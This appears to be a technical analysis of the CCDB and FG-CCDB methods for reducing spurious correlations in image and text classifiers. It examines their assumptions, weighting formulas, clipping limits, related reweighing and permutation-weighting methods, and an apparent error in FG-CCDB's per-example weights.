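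Repeating the selection mainly improves recall for the minority cells. The final classifier improves substantially after the first round and then levels off, so one round is often enough. Overall accuracy of the predicted cells and recall for the smallest one were high when the size of the first sample, $\gamma$, was at most 0.2, but dropped significantly at 0.5. In an earlier version of the work, *Fine-Grained Bias Exploration and Mitigation for Group-Robust Classification*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2025) found no noticeable difference in final performance between first samples of 10% and 30%.

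CCDB, by contrast, did best with $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.5. This may be because CCDB takes its features directly from the network trained on the small sample, whereas FG-CCDB uses that network only to rank examples and then retrains on half of the full dataset in later rounds.

Another test is to give the predicted labels to a method that normally uses human ones. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was about 3 points lower on Waterbirds and 4 points lower on CelebA with predicted labels than with human labels. Labels with an F1 of 0.64 or 0.47 can therefore still be useful, perhaps because it helps to give extra weight to examples the biased model gets wrong, even when their background is ordinary.

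### When the shortcut does not come first

Both procedures depend on the network learning the shortcut faster than the core feature. If it learns the core feature first, CCDB's features describe the bird, and the weights remove the information that the final classifier needs. In FG-CCDB, the biased model would classify almost everything correctly, so the off-diagonal cells would contain only difficult or mislabelled examples, which would get very large weights.

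The assumption is not true of every task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Samples Speak* that treating the simpler feature as spurious fails on coloured digits if the task changes from naming the digit to naming the colour. They also worked out how strong a shortcut must be in a simple model with two equally common classes. The core feature is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class. The shortcut is $+B$ or $-B$ and has the same sign as the core feature with probability $\rho$. A bias-conflicting example lies closer to the average of the other class than to that of its own if

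$$B^2(2\rho-1)>1.$$

The shortcut only has to be about 5% larger than the core feature when it agrees with the label 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, but more than twice as large when it agrees 60% of the time. A weak correlation can therefore leave the minority examples mixed in with the rest of their class, so that a biased model cannot be used to find them.

LaBonte and Muthukumar note that methods such as *Just Train Twice* rely on spurious features being learned faster, but without a theoretical justification. They prove that this happens in a small network whose inputs are strings of bits. Early in training, the shortcut and the intended feature both grow geometrically, but the shortcut gets a head start that increases with input length. This part of the proof requires only that bias-conflicting examples make up a fixed share of the data below one half, a condition that datasets like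 Waterbirds also meet.

The share matters more later on. For a simplified version with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how quickly the core feature then grows:

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the share of bias-conflicting examples. The rate is 0.28 at 5% and 0.09 at 1%, so the core feature needs roughly three times as long to catch up at 1%. This favours stopping early, especially when the bias is mild. In simulations where the core feature did catch up, some neurons carried it and others carried the shortcut, so a feature vector from that network would contain both.

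The proof applies to a network that starts from small random values. For Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues instead start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many bird species. The biased model may therefore have useful bird features before its training begins, which could shorten or remove the period when it has learned the shortcut but not the bird features.

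Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption explicit in *Sebra*, a method that ranks the examples in each class by how many spurious cues they contain. They assume that, at any given step of training, examples with more spurious cues are easier to learn. Over a whole run, however, ERM departs from this order, partly because examples with strong shortcuts interfere with learning the others. *Sebra* therefore removes examples once the network has learned them. If cows usually appear on grass in daylight and camels in the desert at night, the network first learns the background, then the lighting, and finally the animals.

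FG-CCDB filters in the opposite direction, keeping the easy examples and dropping the hard ones. When there are several shortcuts, the examples it keeps tend to agree with all of them, so the network can use any combination. The network can then find images where every shortcut conflicts with the class, but it is less likely to find images where only one conflicts, because the others still predict the right class.

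### CelebA and CivilComments

Zhao and Zhang concede that the biased model may give a weaker signal on two of their benchmarks. One is CelebA, where blond men are the only small group. Its non-blond class is split evenly between men and women, so that class has no dominant shortcut.

Predicted classes are a poor substitute for gender here because about 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. A classifier that used only gender would therefore predict "not blond" for everyone, so its predictions would contain no information about gender.

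Selecting the most confident half can partly correct this. The selection keeps about 69,000 non-blond photographs, and nearly all of them could show men, since the class contains 66,874 photographs of men. Most of the women kept would then be blond, and gender would become a usable rule. If $\beta$ is 70%, at least 30,000 of the non-blond photographs kept must show women, enough to make "not blond" the better guess for women again. This is consistent with the lower F1 at 70%, but it does not explain why 30% does worst.

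In CivilComments, both minority groups are toxic and both majority groups are non-toxic. About 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest, so a classifier that used only such mentions would label every comment non-toxic. The toxic comments that a real biased model misses may be the subtle ones, whether or not they mention an identity. FG-CCDB's final accuracy is still good on both datasets, so extra weight on the model's errors seems to help even when the cells do not match the human groups.

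That is not guaranteed elsewhere. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, a 2025 conference paper, compared several methods with different groupings on image and text tasks. It found that the choice of groups strongly affected performance and that some groupings made the results worse.

### Whether the data can identify the shortcut at all

Examples and labels alone are not enough to identify which feature is spurious, even with unlimited data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN* for data that mixes several environments, or sources where the shortcut agrees with the label to different degrees. They showed that for any such mixture, a different process with different core features could have produced exactly the same data.

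Their example has a binary label and two binary features. In data combined equally from two environments, the first feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. The first could be the core feature, and the second a shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or the second could be the core feature, and the first a shortcut that agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both cases give identical combined data, so a method that receives only this data must make the same choice in both and be wrong in one.

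Lin and colleagues tested this on two datasets of coloured digits. In the first, shape is the core feature and colour is the shortcut, and in the second the roles are reversed. At test time, the shortcut agrees with the label in only 10% of examples.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 21.2% | 74.2% |
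| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the core feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features whose link to the label is the same in every environment. It did well on both datasets, but it used labels showing which environment each example came from. EIIL infers the environments with a biased model and then learns in a similar way. It succeeded when colour was the shortcut and failed badly when colour was the core feature. CCDB and FG-CCDB make the same kind of assumption as EIIL, so they would probably be vulnerable to the same failure.

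A related problem appears in classifying graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a case where two environments reveal which part of a graph is spurious, but once the environments are mixed, the core and spurious parts predict the label equally well. Two methods that try to recover the environments failed here and did worse than ERM. The paper proposes also assuming that either the core part or the spurious part is consistently the stronger predictor.

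On Waterbirds, assuming that the core feature is the better predictor would be enough to identify it, because the bird predicts the label almost perfectly and the background does so only 95% of the time. CCDB instead assumes that the core feature is slower to learn, which also holds on Waterbirds. Both assumptions come from knowledge of the task, and the training data cannot confirm them. Chen and colleagues observe that methods that infer groups already build in some knowledge of the spurious features or of how they relate to the label.

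Additional information can replace part of the assumption. Lin and colleagues derived conditions under which an extra variable, such as when or where each example was collected, makes the core features identifiable. The variable doesn't have to indicate the shortcut, but the shortcut's link to the label must differ across the variable's values.

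## Learning a weight for every example

The second stage of CCDB uses the biased model's feature vectors to learn one weight for each training example. The vectors stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the feature distribution in each class as close as possible to that of the whole training set.

### Measuring the mismatch

The objective calls for a KL divergence between each class's distribution and the marginal, but nobody knows these distributions exactly. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat each one as a Gaussian, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe completely. They also replace the KL divergence with the 2-Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions were piles of sand, the square of this distance would be the smallest average squared distance the grains could travel to turn one pile into the other.

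For two Gaussians there is an exact formula. If class $c$ has mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and the whole training set has mean $\bar\mu$ and covariance $\bar\Sigma$, then

$$W_2^2=\|\mu_c-\bar\mu\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_c+\bar\Sigma-2\left(\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma_c\,\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term compares the centres of the two distributions. The second compares how widely the features spread and how they vary together. With a single feature, it is just the squared difference between the two standard deviations. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), Dowson and Landau showed this clean separation for multivariate normal distributions and emphasised that the covariance term is itself a natural measure of distance between covariance matrices.

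Unlike the KL divergence between two Gaussians, the Wasserstein formula doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix. That inverse becomes unstable when the features hardly vary in some direction, and the compactness penalty in CCDB's first stage encourages such features.

But the Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying a feature by ten increases its contribution to the squared distance a hundredfold but leaves the KL divergence unchanged. The features with the largest spread will therefore influence the learned weights most. That suits CCDB if the shortcut dominates those features, which the biased model is meant to ensure.

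### The optimisation

Weights change a class's distribution by changing its mean and covariance. For weights $w_i$ that sum to one within class $c$,

$$\mu_c(w)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} w_i z_i,\qquad \Sigma_c(w)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} w_i\,(z_i-\mu_c(w))(z_i-\mu_c(w))^\top.$$

The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Run the biased model over the training set, store every feature vector, and compute $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ once, with all examples counting equally.
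2. Give each example an adjustable number $v_i$, called a logit. Clip it to the range from $-T$ to $T$, and turn the clipped logits $\tilde v_i$ of each class into weights with a softmax: $w_i=e^{\tilde v_i}/\sum_{j:\,y_j=c}e^{\tilde v_j}$.
3. Compute the squared distance between each weighted class and the fixed marginal, and average it over the classes.
4. Change the logits to reduce this average, and repeat steps 2 to 4.

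The softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights in each class sum to one, so the optimiser can change the logits without breaking either constraint. For step 4, Zhao and colleagues use Adam, a standard gradient method, with a learning rate of 0.01 for 1,000 iterations on every dataset. That should be enough, because Adam moves a logit by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a logit that starts at zero can reach a limit of 1.5 in about 150 steps.

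The problem is also easier than most in deep learning because, with the features fixed, the squared distance is a convex function of the weights, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Any difficulty comes from the features or the choice of target.

The sum-to-one constraint also gives each class the same total weight. In Waterbirds, the average weight is 1/1,113 for a waterbird image and 1/3,682 for a landbird image, so a waterbird counts 3.3 times as much even before the optimiser changes any weights. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave the entropy term out of the optimisation.

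### Storage and running time

Step 3 uses all training examples at once, because changing one logit changes every weight in its class. The features of the whole dataset must therefore fit in memory. Zhao and colleagues measured the cost on a single A40 GPU:

| Dataset | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.34 MB | 39 s |
| Coloured MNIST | 6.71 MB | 80 s |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 22.00 MB | 114 s |
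| CelebA | 79.48 MB | 232 s |

These times don't include training the biased model or the final classifier. The storage figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are both consistent with storing 128 four-byte numbers per image. CelebA has 34 times as many images as Waterbirds but took only six times as long.

CCDB has to store and process features for the whole dataset, which Zhao and Zhang count as a drawback, but it is a minor one at this scale. Even for the 1.28 million images in the usual ImageNet training set, vectors of the same length would take only about 650 MB. The number of classes could be a bigger problem, since each step needs a separate matrix square root for every class, and ImageNet has a thousand classes.

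### A class of ten examples

A small case with one feature shows what the optimiser does. Class A has nine examples at $+1$ and one at $-1$, and class B is the mirror image. The whole dataset has ten examples at each value, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Class A has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Its squared distance from the marginal is

$$(0.8-0)^2+(0.6-1)^2=0.64+0.16=0.80,$$

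and the distance for class B is the same.

Now let the lone example at $-1$ have weight $p$, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. The squared distance becomes

$$2-4\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This equals 0.80 at $p=0.1$, falls steadily as $p$ grows, and reaches 0 at $p=0.5$. The lone example then has half the weight of its class and each of the others has 1/18, a ratio of nine to one. After the opposite change in class B, the feature no longer predicts the class. But the uneven weights reduce class A's ten examples to the equivalent of only 3.6 equally weighted ones.

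Without a fixed marginal, the target would move with the weights. In the same example, class B could then put almost all its weight on its lone example at $+1$, and class A could do the same with its nine examples there. The two classes would match and the distance would be close to zero, but class B would be little more than a single example. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a fixed marginal is consistent with the goal, because the marginal stays the same if every class matches it.

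### What clipping permits

Since every logit lies between $-T$ and $T$, two weights in the same class can differ by a factor of at most $e^{2T}$, which is about 20 for $T=1.5$ and 55 for $T=2$. Either limit would have allowed an exact match in the ten-example class, which needed a factor of nine, but real datasets often need a much larger factor.

If a share $m$ of a class is bias-conflicting, clipping limits the share of the class's weight that these examples can have to

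$$\frac{m\,e^{2T}}{m\,e^{2T}+1-m}.$$

They reach this limit only if they all get the largest possible weight and all the other examples get the smallest. Waterbirds on land would then have a total weight of $56\times 20.1=1{,}125$, against 1,057 for waterbirds on water, which is 52% of the class's total weight. Matching the marginal exactly requires 74%. The next table makes the same comparison for each dataset, using Zhao and colleagues' settings and the known group sizes.

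| Examples to be weighted up | T | Unweighted share of class | Highest share allowed | Share for an exact match | T for an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 5.0% | 52% | 74% | 2.0 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 1.5 | 5.7% | 55% | 42% | 1.2 |
| Toxic comments without an identity (CivilComments) | 1.5 | 42% | 93% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Coloured MNIST, 5% conflicting | 2 | 5% | 74% | 90% | 2.6 |
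| Coloured MNIST, 0.5% conflicting | 2 | 0.5% | 22% | 90% | 3.7 |

The two coloured MNIST rows also apply to corrupted CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and the same value of $T$. Exact matching is so demanding on coloured MNIST because each of the ten colours makes up about 10% of the whole dataset, so the colour that covers almost all the digits in a class must fall to the same share of that class's weight.

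So the limit allows an exact match on CelebA and CivilComments, but on the other three datasets the weights can only weaken the shortcut. On coloured MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, predicting the digit from its colour would still be right on at least 78% of the weighted data, compared with 99.5% before weighting and 10% after an exact match. Waterbirds can get much closer to an exact match. If the landbirds match the marginal and the waterbirds get as close to it as the limit allows, predicting the label from the background is right on 61% of the weighted data. The background then carries about 0.04 bits of information about the label, down from 0.54.

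The fixed target partly explains the remaining gap on Waterbirds. With a different target, CCDB could have removed the link between bird class and background completely, because splitting each class evenly between land and water needs weight ratios of about 19, just under the limit of 20. With the fixed target, the landbirds stay at 74% land, and the limit prevents the waterbirds from going above 52%.

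Zhao and colleagues write that in the ideal case the weighted features and the label become independent. With these settings, independence is often impossible even with perfect features. Their abstract has become more careful about this, changing from "dismantling" spurious correlations in the 2025 version to "mitigating" them in the 2026 conference version.

### Choosing the limit

The choice of $T$ for clipping affects the results. Zhao and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 3.0. On Waterbirds, a value around 1.5 worked best. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with fewer than 5% conflicting images, a value around 2.5 was better, although their list of settings gives 2 for that dataset.

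The Waterbirds result is more surprising, because exact matching becomes possible at $T=2$ but a lower limit does better. This is probably because exact matching relies too heavily on a few images. At the limit for $T=1.5$, the 56 waterbirds on land have 26% of all the weight, compared with 37% for an exact match, and the effective sample size is about 730 instead of 385. A lower limit also reduces the damage from images that are mislabelled or unusual for reasons other than their background.

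On corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is so strong that the benefits of a larger $T$ outweigh its drawbacks. With 0.5% conflicting images, raising $T$ from 2 to 2.5 increases their maximum share of the total weight from 22% to 43%. Even $T=3$, the largest value in the experiment, is too small for an exact match when 2% or fewer of the images are conflicting.

As with $\gamma$, this finding is hard to apply without group labels, because the best $T$ depends on how biased the dataset is. Zhao and Zhang criticise other methods for depending on hand-picked settings that control how much extra weight minority groups get, and they describe CCDB as working without a search for such settings, but $T$ is one. However, Zhao and colleagues used only two values of $T$ across five datasets, and the optimiser still determines which examples get the large weights.

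### The weights that CCDB learns

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhao and colleagues found that the minority groups (waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and blond men) get weights roughly ten times those of the majority groups. The optimiser had no group labels, so this is good evidence that the biased features identify the right examples to upweight.

The weights also fall short of an exact match. If the factor of ten applies within each class, waterbirds on land would have about 35% of their class's weight. That is seven times their original share, but below the 52% that clipping allows and less than half of the 74% needed. Blond men would have about 38%, close to the 42% needed. Landbirds on water would have about 34%, more than the 26% needed, so the factor can only be a rough average over the groups.

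It isn't clear why the waterbirds on land stop short of the limit. Some of them may have features similar to those of other waterbirds, perhaps because the biased model memorised these images or because they show little background. The optimiser uses only the features, so nothing would lead it to give those images a large weight, and any error in the first stage carries over into the weights.

For coloured MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues report relatively high weights for the bias-conflicting images and weights close to zero for the rest. Small weights can still leave much of the shortcut in place, because they add up over many images. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, five of them bias-conflicting, and each of the five weighs 55 times as much as any other image. If the other images each have a weight of 1, the five total 275 and the other 995 total 995, so the images that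 follow the shortcut still have 78% of the weight.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated their correlation check after reweighting, and this time most feature dimensions correlated strongly with the class and weakly with the shortcut. The check uses test images, which the example weights don't affect, so the features in the second check presumably come from a network trained on the weighted data. If so, the result is evidence that the weights help the final classifier, but it doesn't measure how much of the link between label and shortcut remains in the weighted training set.

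### What the mean and covariance miss

Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ. Suppose a feature measures a photograph's brightness relative to the average. In one distribution, half the photographs are at $-1$ and half at $+1$. In the other, three quarters are at 0, one eighth at $-2$ and one eighth at $+2$. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so CCDB's formula gives a distance of zero between them. The true squared distance is 1, because turning one distribution into the other requires moving every photograph's value by one unit.

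Now suppose that 90% of class A follows the first pattern and 10% the second, while class B has the opposite proportions. Anyone who knows how far a photograph is from average brightness can name its class correctly 90% of the time. Weights could remove this shortcut by giving the unusual 10% of each class half of that class's total weight. But both classes already match the marginal in mean and variance, so CCDB has nothing to correct when the weights are equal. A neural network could use the shortcut, but a linear classifier couldn't, because the shortcut lies in the size of the feature and not its sign.

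This is an instance of a general result. *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (2026) credits Gelbrich with proving that the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound on the true distance between any two distributions with those means and covariances. The bound is exact for two Gaussians and, more generally, for two elliptical distributions (those with elliptical contours) whose densities fall off from the centre in the same way. A positive value therefore means the distributions differ, but they can also differ when the value is zero. In the ten-example class, the formula gave 0.80, but the true squared distance was 1.6 because 40% of the class had to move by two units.

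Zhao and Zhang's main criticism of CCDB is that a single Gaussian is too simple for real data, where hidden cues often split a class into several clusters. They argue that the coarse matching leaves some of the spurious correlation in place.

Matching the means can still work when the biased features form several clusters. If they form one tight cluster for land and another for water, the mean of a class depends only on how its weight is divided between the two, so matching the mean also matches the backgrounds. The same holds for ten colours if the ten cluster centres point in sufficiently different directions, and a vector of 128 numbers has more than enough dimensions for that. The formula fails when clusters line up, as in the brightness example, or when they are so loose that the optimiser can shift the mean without changing the mix of backgrounds. This may partly explain why the compactness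 penalty helped so much on Waterbirds and corrupted CIFAR-10.

The number of weights matters too. A vector of 128 features has 128 means and 8,256 distinct variances and covariances. The 1,113 waterbirds don't provide enough weights to match all of these exactly, unless many features are redundant. CelebA's blond class has 24,267 weights, so many sets of weights might match equally well, and some might not balance gender.

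Statisticians who estimate treatment effects face a similar problem and have a more thorough measure, the energy distance. It compares the average distance between examples from different distributions with the average distance between examples from the same distribution. As *Inverse Probability Weighting of Count Exposures in the Presence of Missing Data* (2026) explains, it is zero only when the distributions are identical, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which moments (such as the mean and variance) to match. The energy distance between the two brightness patterns is 0.625.

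*Energy Balancing of Covariate Distributions* (2020) uses this measure to choose weights that make each treatment group resemble the full sample, much as CCDB does with classes. It also constrains the weights so that they don't vary too much, whereas CCDB clips them. The paper recommends the weighted energy distance as a check on weights from any other method, so it could be used to check CCDB's. The drawback is that computing the distance requires comparing examples in pairs, and CelebA has about 13 billion pairs of training images. CCDB needs only a mean and a covariance matrix for each class. FG-CCDB counts examples in cells, so it needs neither pairs nor Gaussians.

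## Computing weights from shortcut labels

Once every training example has a shortcut label, the weights follow from counting. The counts give the joint distribution $P(s,y)$ of shortcut and class label, and each example gets the weight

$$W(s,y)=\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}.$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if shortcut and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Since $P(s,y)=P(y)\,P(s|y)$, the weight equals $P(s)/P(s|y)$, the multiplier that matched each Waterbirds class to the marginal. The calculation is the same whether a person or a biased model supplied the shortcut labels.

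### Reweighing in fairness research

Research on discrimination used the formula well before CCDB. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call it reweighing and credit an earlier paper that their article extends. They wanted to train classifiers on records of biased decisions, such as hiring decisions, without reproducing the bias. Deleting the sensitive attribute isn't always enough, because other attributes can reveal it.

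Their worked example has ten job applicants, five men and five women:

| Applicants | Number | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |

Before weighting, the employer accepted 80% of the men and 40% of the women. After weighting, both rates are 60%, which is also the overall rate in the original data.

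For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders instead resample each group to the size it would have if the two attributes were unrelated. The formula sets each group's total weight but not how to divide it among the group's members, so the examples can be chosen in different ways. One version draws them at random within the group. Another duplicates or removes the examples closest to the decision boundary, where they expect discrimination to have had the most effect. In their experiments, this second version was among the best at reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

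Reweighing leaves the class sizes unchanged, so landbirds would still have 77% of the weight in Waterbirds. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) uses $1/P(y|s)$ instead, which also gives the classes equal total weight. Only 56 of the 3,554 Waterbirds images with a land background show a waterbird, so each of those gets a weight of 63, compared with 1.02 for a landbird on land. Both formulas remove the link between bird and background, but equalising the classes reduces the effective sample size from about 1,190 to 385.

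### Permutation weighting

Counting becomes unreliable when the shortcut is continuous, like brightness, or combines many attributes, because most combinations then occur once or not at all. Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019), in *Permutation Weighting*, estimate the same ratio with a classifier:

1. Pair each example's label with its shortcut attributes.
2. Copy these pairs and shuffle the labels at random. This breaks the link between label and shortcut but leaves each of them as common as before.
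3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a pair comes from the shuffled copy.
4. Give each real example the weight $\eta/(1-\eta)$.

If the two sets of pairs are equally large, a perfect classifier would estimate

$$\eta=\frac{P(s)P(y)}{P(s)P(y)+P(s,y)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}=\frac{P(s)P(y)}{P(s,y)}.$$

In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the real pairs and would make up about 17.2% of the shuffled ones. A classifier should therefore assign such a pair a 93.6% probability of being shuffled, and the odds of 0.936 to 0.064 give the exact multiplier of 14.7.

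Arbour and colleagues developed the method for causal inference, where the "label" might be a medical treatment and the attributes are patient characteristics that influenced who received it. They show that the ratio equals the stabilised inverse propensity weight, a standard weight in that field. An advantage of estimating it this way is that the classifier only has to separate two kinds of pairs, however many values the treatment or the attributes have. Arbour and colleagues also prove that a more accurate classifier leaves less imbalance, so researchers can choose its settings by cross-validation. The classifier's probabilities must be well calibrated, which requires a suitable training loss such as the logistic loss. A single shuffle can leave some imbalance by chance, so they average the weights over several shuffles.

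The method could also replace the Gaussian matching in CCDB. A sufficiently flexible classifier would detect any difference between the classes' feature distributions, including those that the mean and covariance miss. But the weight for features $z$ equals $P(y)/P(y|z)$, which has no upper limit. If the features almost determine the label, the few examples with a different label get very large weights, which CCDB's clipping would limit.

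### Debugging concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predicts the label from those scores. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), Enouen and Galhotra let a user mark the concepts that should not matter, and use the model's scores for those concepts as shortcut labels. Because these scores are continuous and often number several per image, they use permutation weighting to turn them into example weights. Their full method, CBDebug, also alters low-weight images by mixing in pictures of the unwanted concepts.

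Six graduate students marked concepts for two kinds of model. PIP-Net's concepts are image patches, while Post-hoc CBM's are words and phrases. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

| Model | Original | Concepts removed, ordinary retraining | Weights only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 71.9% | 72.5% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 25.8% | 33.2% | 55.6% | 51.9% |

Weighting made a large difference for Post-hoc CBM and little for PIP-Net. The results for Post-hoc CBM had standard deviations of about 15 points, and pairs of users agreed on only 51% of its concepts. In another experiment, a language model marked the concepts for CelebA, and weighting alone raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 53.3%.

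Enouen and Galhotra also list the average weight in each Waterbirds group for one user, which makes it possible to compare the estimated weights with the exact ones:

| Group | Exact weight | Average estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 5.18 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.27 | 0.6 |

All four estimates are closer to 1 than they should be. With these weights, the background still carries about 0.14 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.54 before weighting. The estimates are probably off partly because concept scores are a noisy record of the background. The number of cross-validation folds also matters. The average weight for waterbirds on land rose from 5.5 with two folds to 8.3 with ten.

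A person decides which concepts are spurious, so this approach, unlike CCDB, doesn't have to assume that the shortcut is the feature a network learns first. But the person can only reject concepts that the model displays.

### The FG-CCDB formula

FG-CCDB goes back to counting, using the classes that its biased model predicts as shortcut labels. Zhao and Zhang arrange the counts in a confusion matrix $M$, where $M_{ij}$ is the number of examples with predicted class $i$ and true class $j$. If the biased model identified every background in Waterbirds correctly, the matrix would be

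$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3498 & 56\\ 184 & 1057\end{pmatrix},$$

with land and water as the rows and landbirds and waterbirds as the columns.

Dividing each column by its total gives the matrix $P$, whose columns are the class-conditional distributions. Adding up each row and dividing by the size of the dataset gives the marginal $q$:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.950 & 0.050\\ 0.050 & 0.950\end{pmatrix},\qquad q=\begin{pmatrix}0.741\\ 0.259\end{pmatrix}.$$

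The multiplier for each cell is then

$$W_{ij}=\frac{q_i}{P_{ij}},$$

which is the reweighing formula again. Multiplying every example's weight by $W$ changes a cell's share of its class from $P_{ij}$ to $W_{ij}P_{ij}=q_i$, so every class matches the marginal exactly. CCDB needs a thousand optimisation steps to get near this result, and FG-CCDB needs one division per cell, of which there are four in Waterbirds and a hundred in a ten-class dataset.

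However, Zhao and Zhang then divide by the cell's count to get the weight of a single example:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}}{M_{ij}}.$$

A sampler draws training examples with probabilities proportional to $w$. They describe this division as spreading a cell's weight evenly over its examples, and say it also corrects class imbalance because larger cells get smaller weights.

### What the extra division does

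If each of a cell's $M_{ij}$ examples weighs $W_{ij}/M_{ij}$, the cell's total weight is $W_{ij}$. The total should be $q_i$, so the division is incorrect. The next table shows the result for Waterbirds with the true groups.

| Group | Share of class, unweighted | Share needed to match the marginal | Share with $w=W/M$ | Share of all weight with $w=W/M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95.0% | 74.1% | 13.1% | 3.7% |
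| Landbird on water | 5.0% | 25.9% | 86.9% | 24.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 5.0% | 74.1% | 98.2% | 70.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 95.0% | 25.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

These weights reverse the shortcut instead of removing it. Predicting landbird on land and waterbird on water was right on 95% of the data before weighting, but is right on only 5% of the weighted data, so the opposite rule is now right on 95%. The background carries 0.57 bits of information about the label, slightly more than the 0.54 bits before weighting. Waterbirds have 72% of the weight, so the classes are also unbalanced. The 56 waterbirds on land dominate the weighted data, which reduces the effective sample size to about 109.

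On CelebA, with the true groups, the same formula would give blond men 92% of the blond class's weight and 74% of the whole dataset's weight. Matching the marginal requires them to have 42% of the blond class's weight.

Dividing $W_{ij}$ by the class size instead of the cell size would fix the formula, because each cell would then have a total weight of $q_i$. Every class would match the marginal and have the same total weight, as the objective requires. The resulting weight equals $1/P(y|s)$ up to a constant factor.

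The error matters much less with ten classes. Suppose each digit in coloured MNIST has its usual colour in 95% of images, and the other nine colours share the remaining 5% evenly. Dividing by $M$ leaves the usual colour with less than 0.1% of its class's weight, when it should have 10%. A colour then rules out one digit but doesn't help distinguish the other nine. A guess based on colour alone is therefore right 11% of the time instead of 10%, whereas with two classes, ruling out one leaves only the correct answer.

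It also makes the method more sensitive to very small cells, which are common with ten classes. Within a class, $w$ is inversely proportional to the square of the cell's count, because the count enters through both $P$ and $M$. An image alone in its cell therefore weighs nine times as much as an image in a cell of three with the same predicted class frequency $q_i$. Under exact matching, it would weigh three times as much. If that image is mislabelled or the biased model put it in the wrong cell, the error has a large effect. CCDB limits such ratios by clipping, but FG-CCDB does not limit them.

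It isn't certain that the experiments used the weights as printed, but one figure suggests they did. Zhao and Zhang mention a ratio of 1,000 between the largest and smallest weights. On Waterbirds, the printed formula gives a ratio of about 1,180, which is much closer to 1,000 than the 62 given by exact matching. The 2025 preprint by Zhao and colleagues contains the same two equations, so the division is unlikely to be a late misprint. The conference paper links to the code, where anyone who wants to use the method can check which weights the sampler receives.

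### The case for stronger weights

Zhao and Zhang present the larger ratio as an advantage. They argue that giving majority and minority cells equal total weight is not enough, because the majority cells are usually more diverse. The 3,498 landbirds on land show many more individual birds and backgrounds than the 56 waterbirds on land. Even with equal weight, a network might learn more from the larger cell, so the smaller one may need extra weight. The 2025 preprint gives the formula without this argument and justifies the division only as a correction for class imbalance.

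The premise is reasonable, but the printed weights underuse the majority group. The sampler would draw each of the 56 waterbirds on land about once in every 80 draws, and each landbird on land about once in 94,000. The network could easily memorise the 56 waterbirds and would learn very little from the variety in the majority.

*Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) argues the opposite, that with limited data standard weights usually give minority groups too much influence. These weights make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target distribution, but the trained model then depends heavily on a few examples. The paper therefore argues that the best weights for a finite sample are different. CCDB's results on Waterbirds fit this, since it did better with a clipping limit too low for an exact match.

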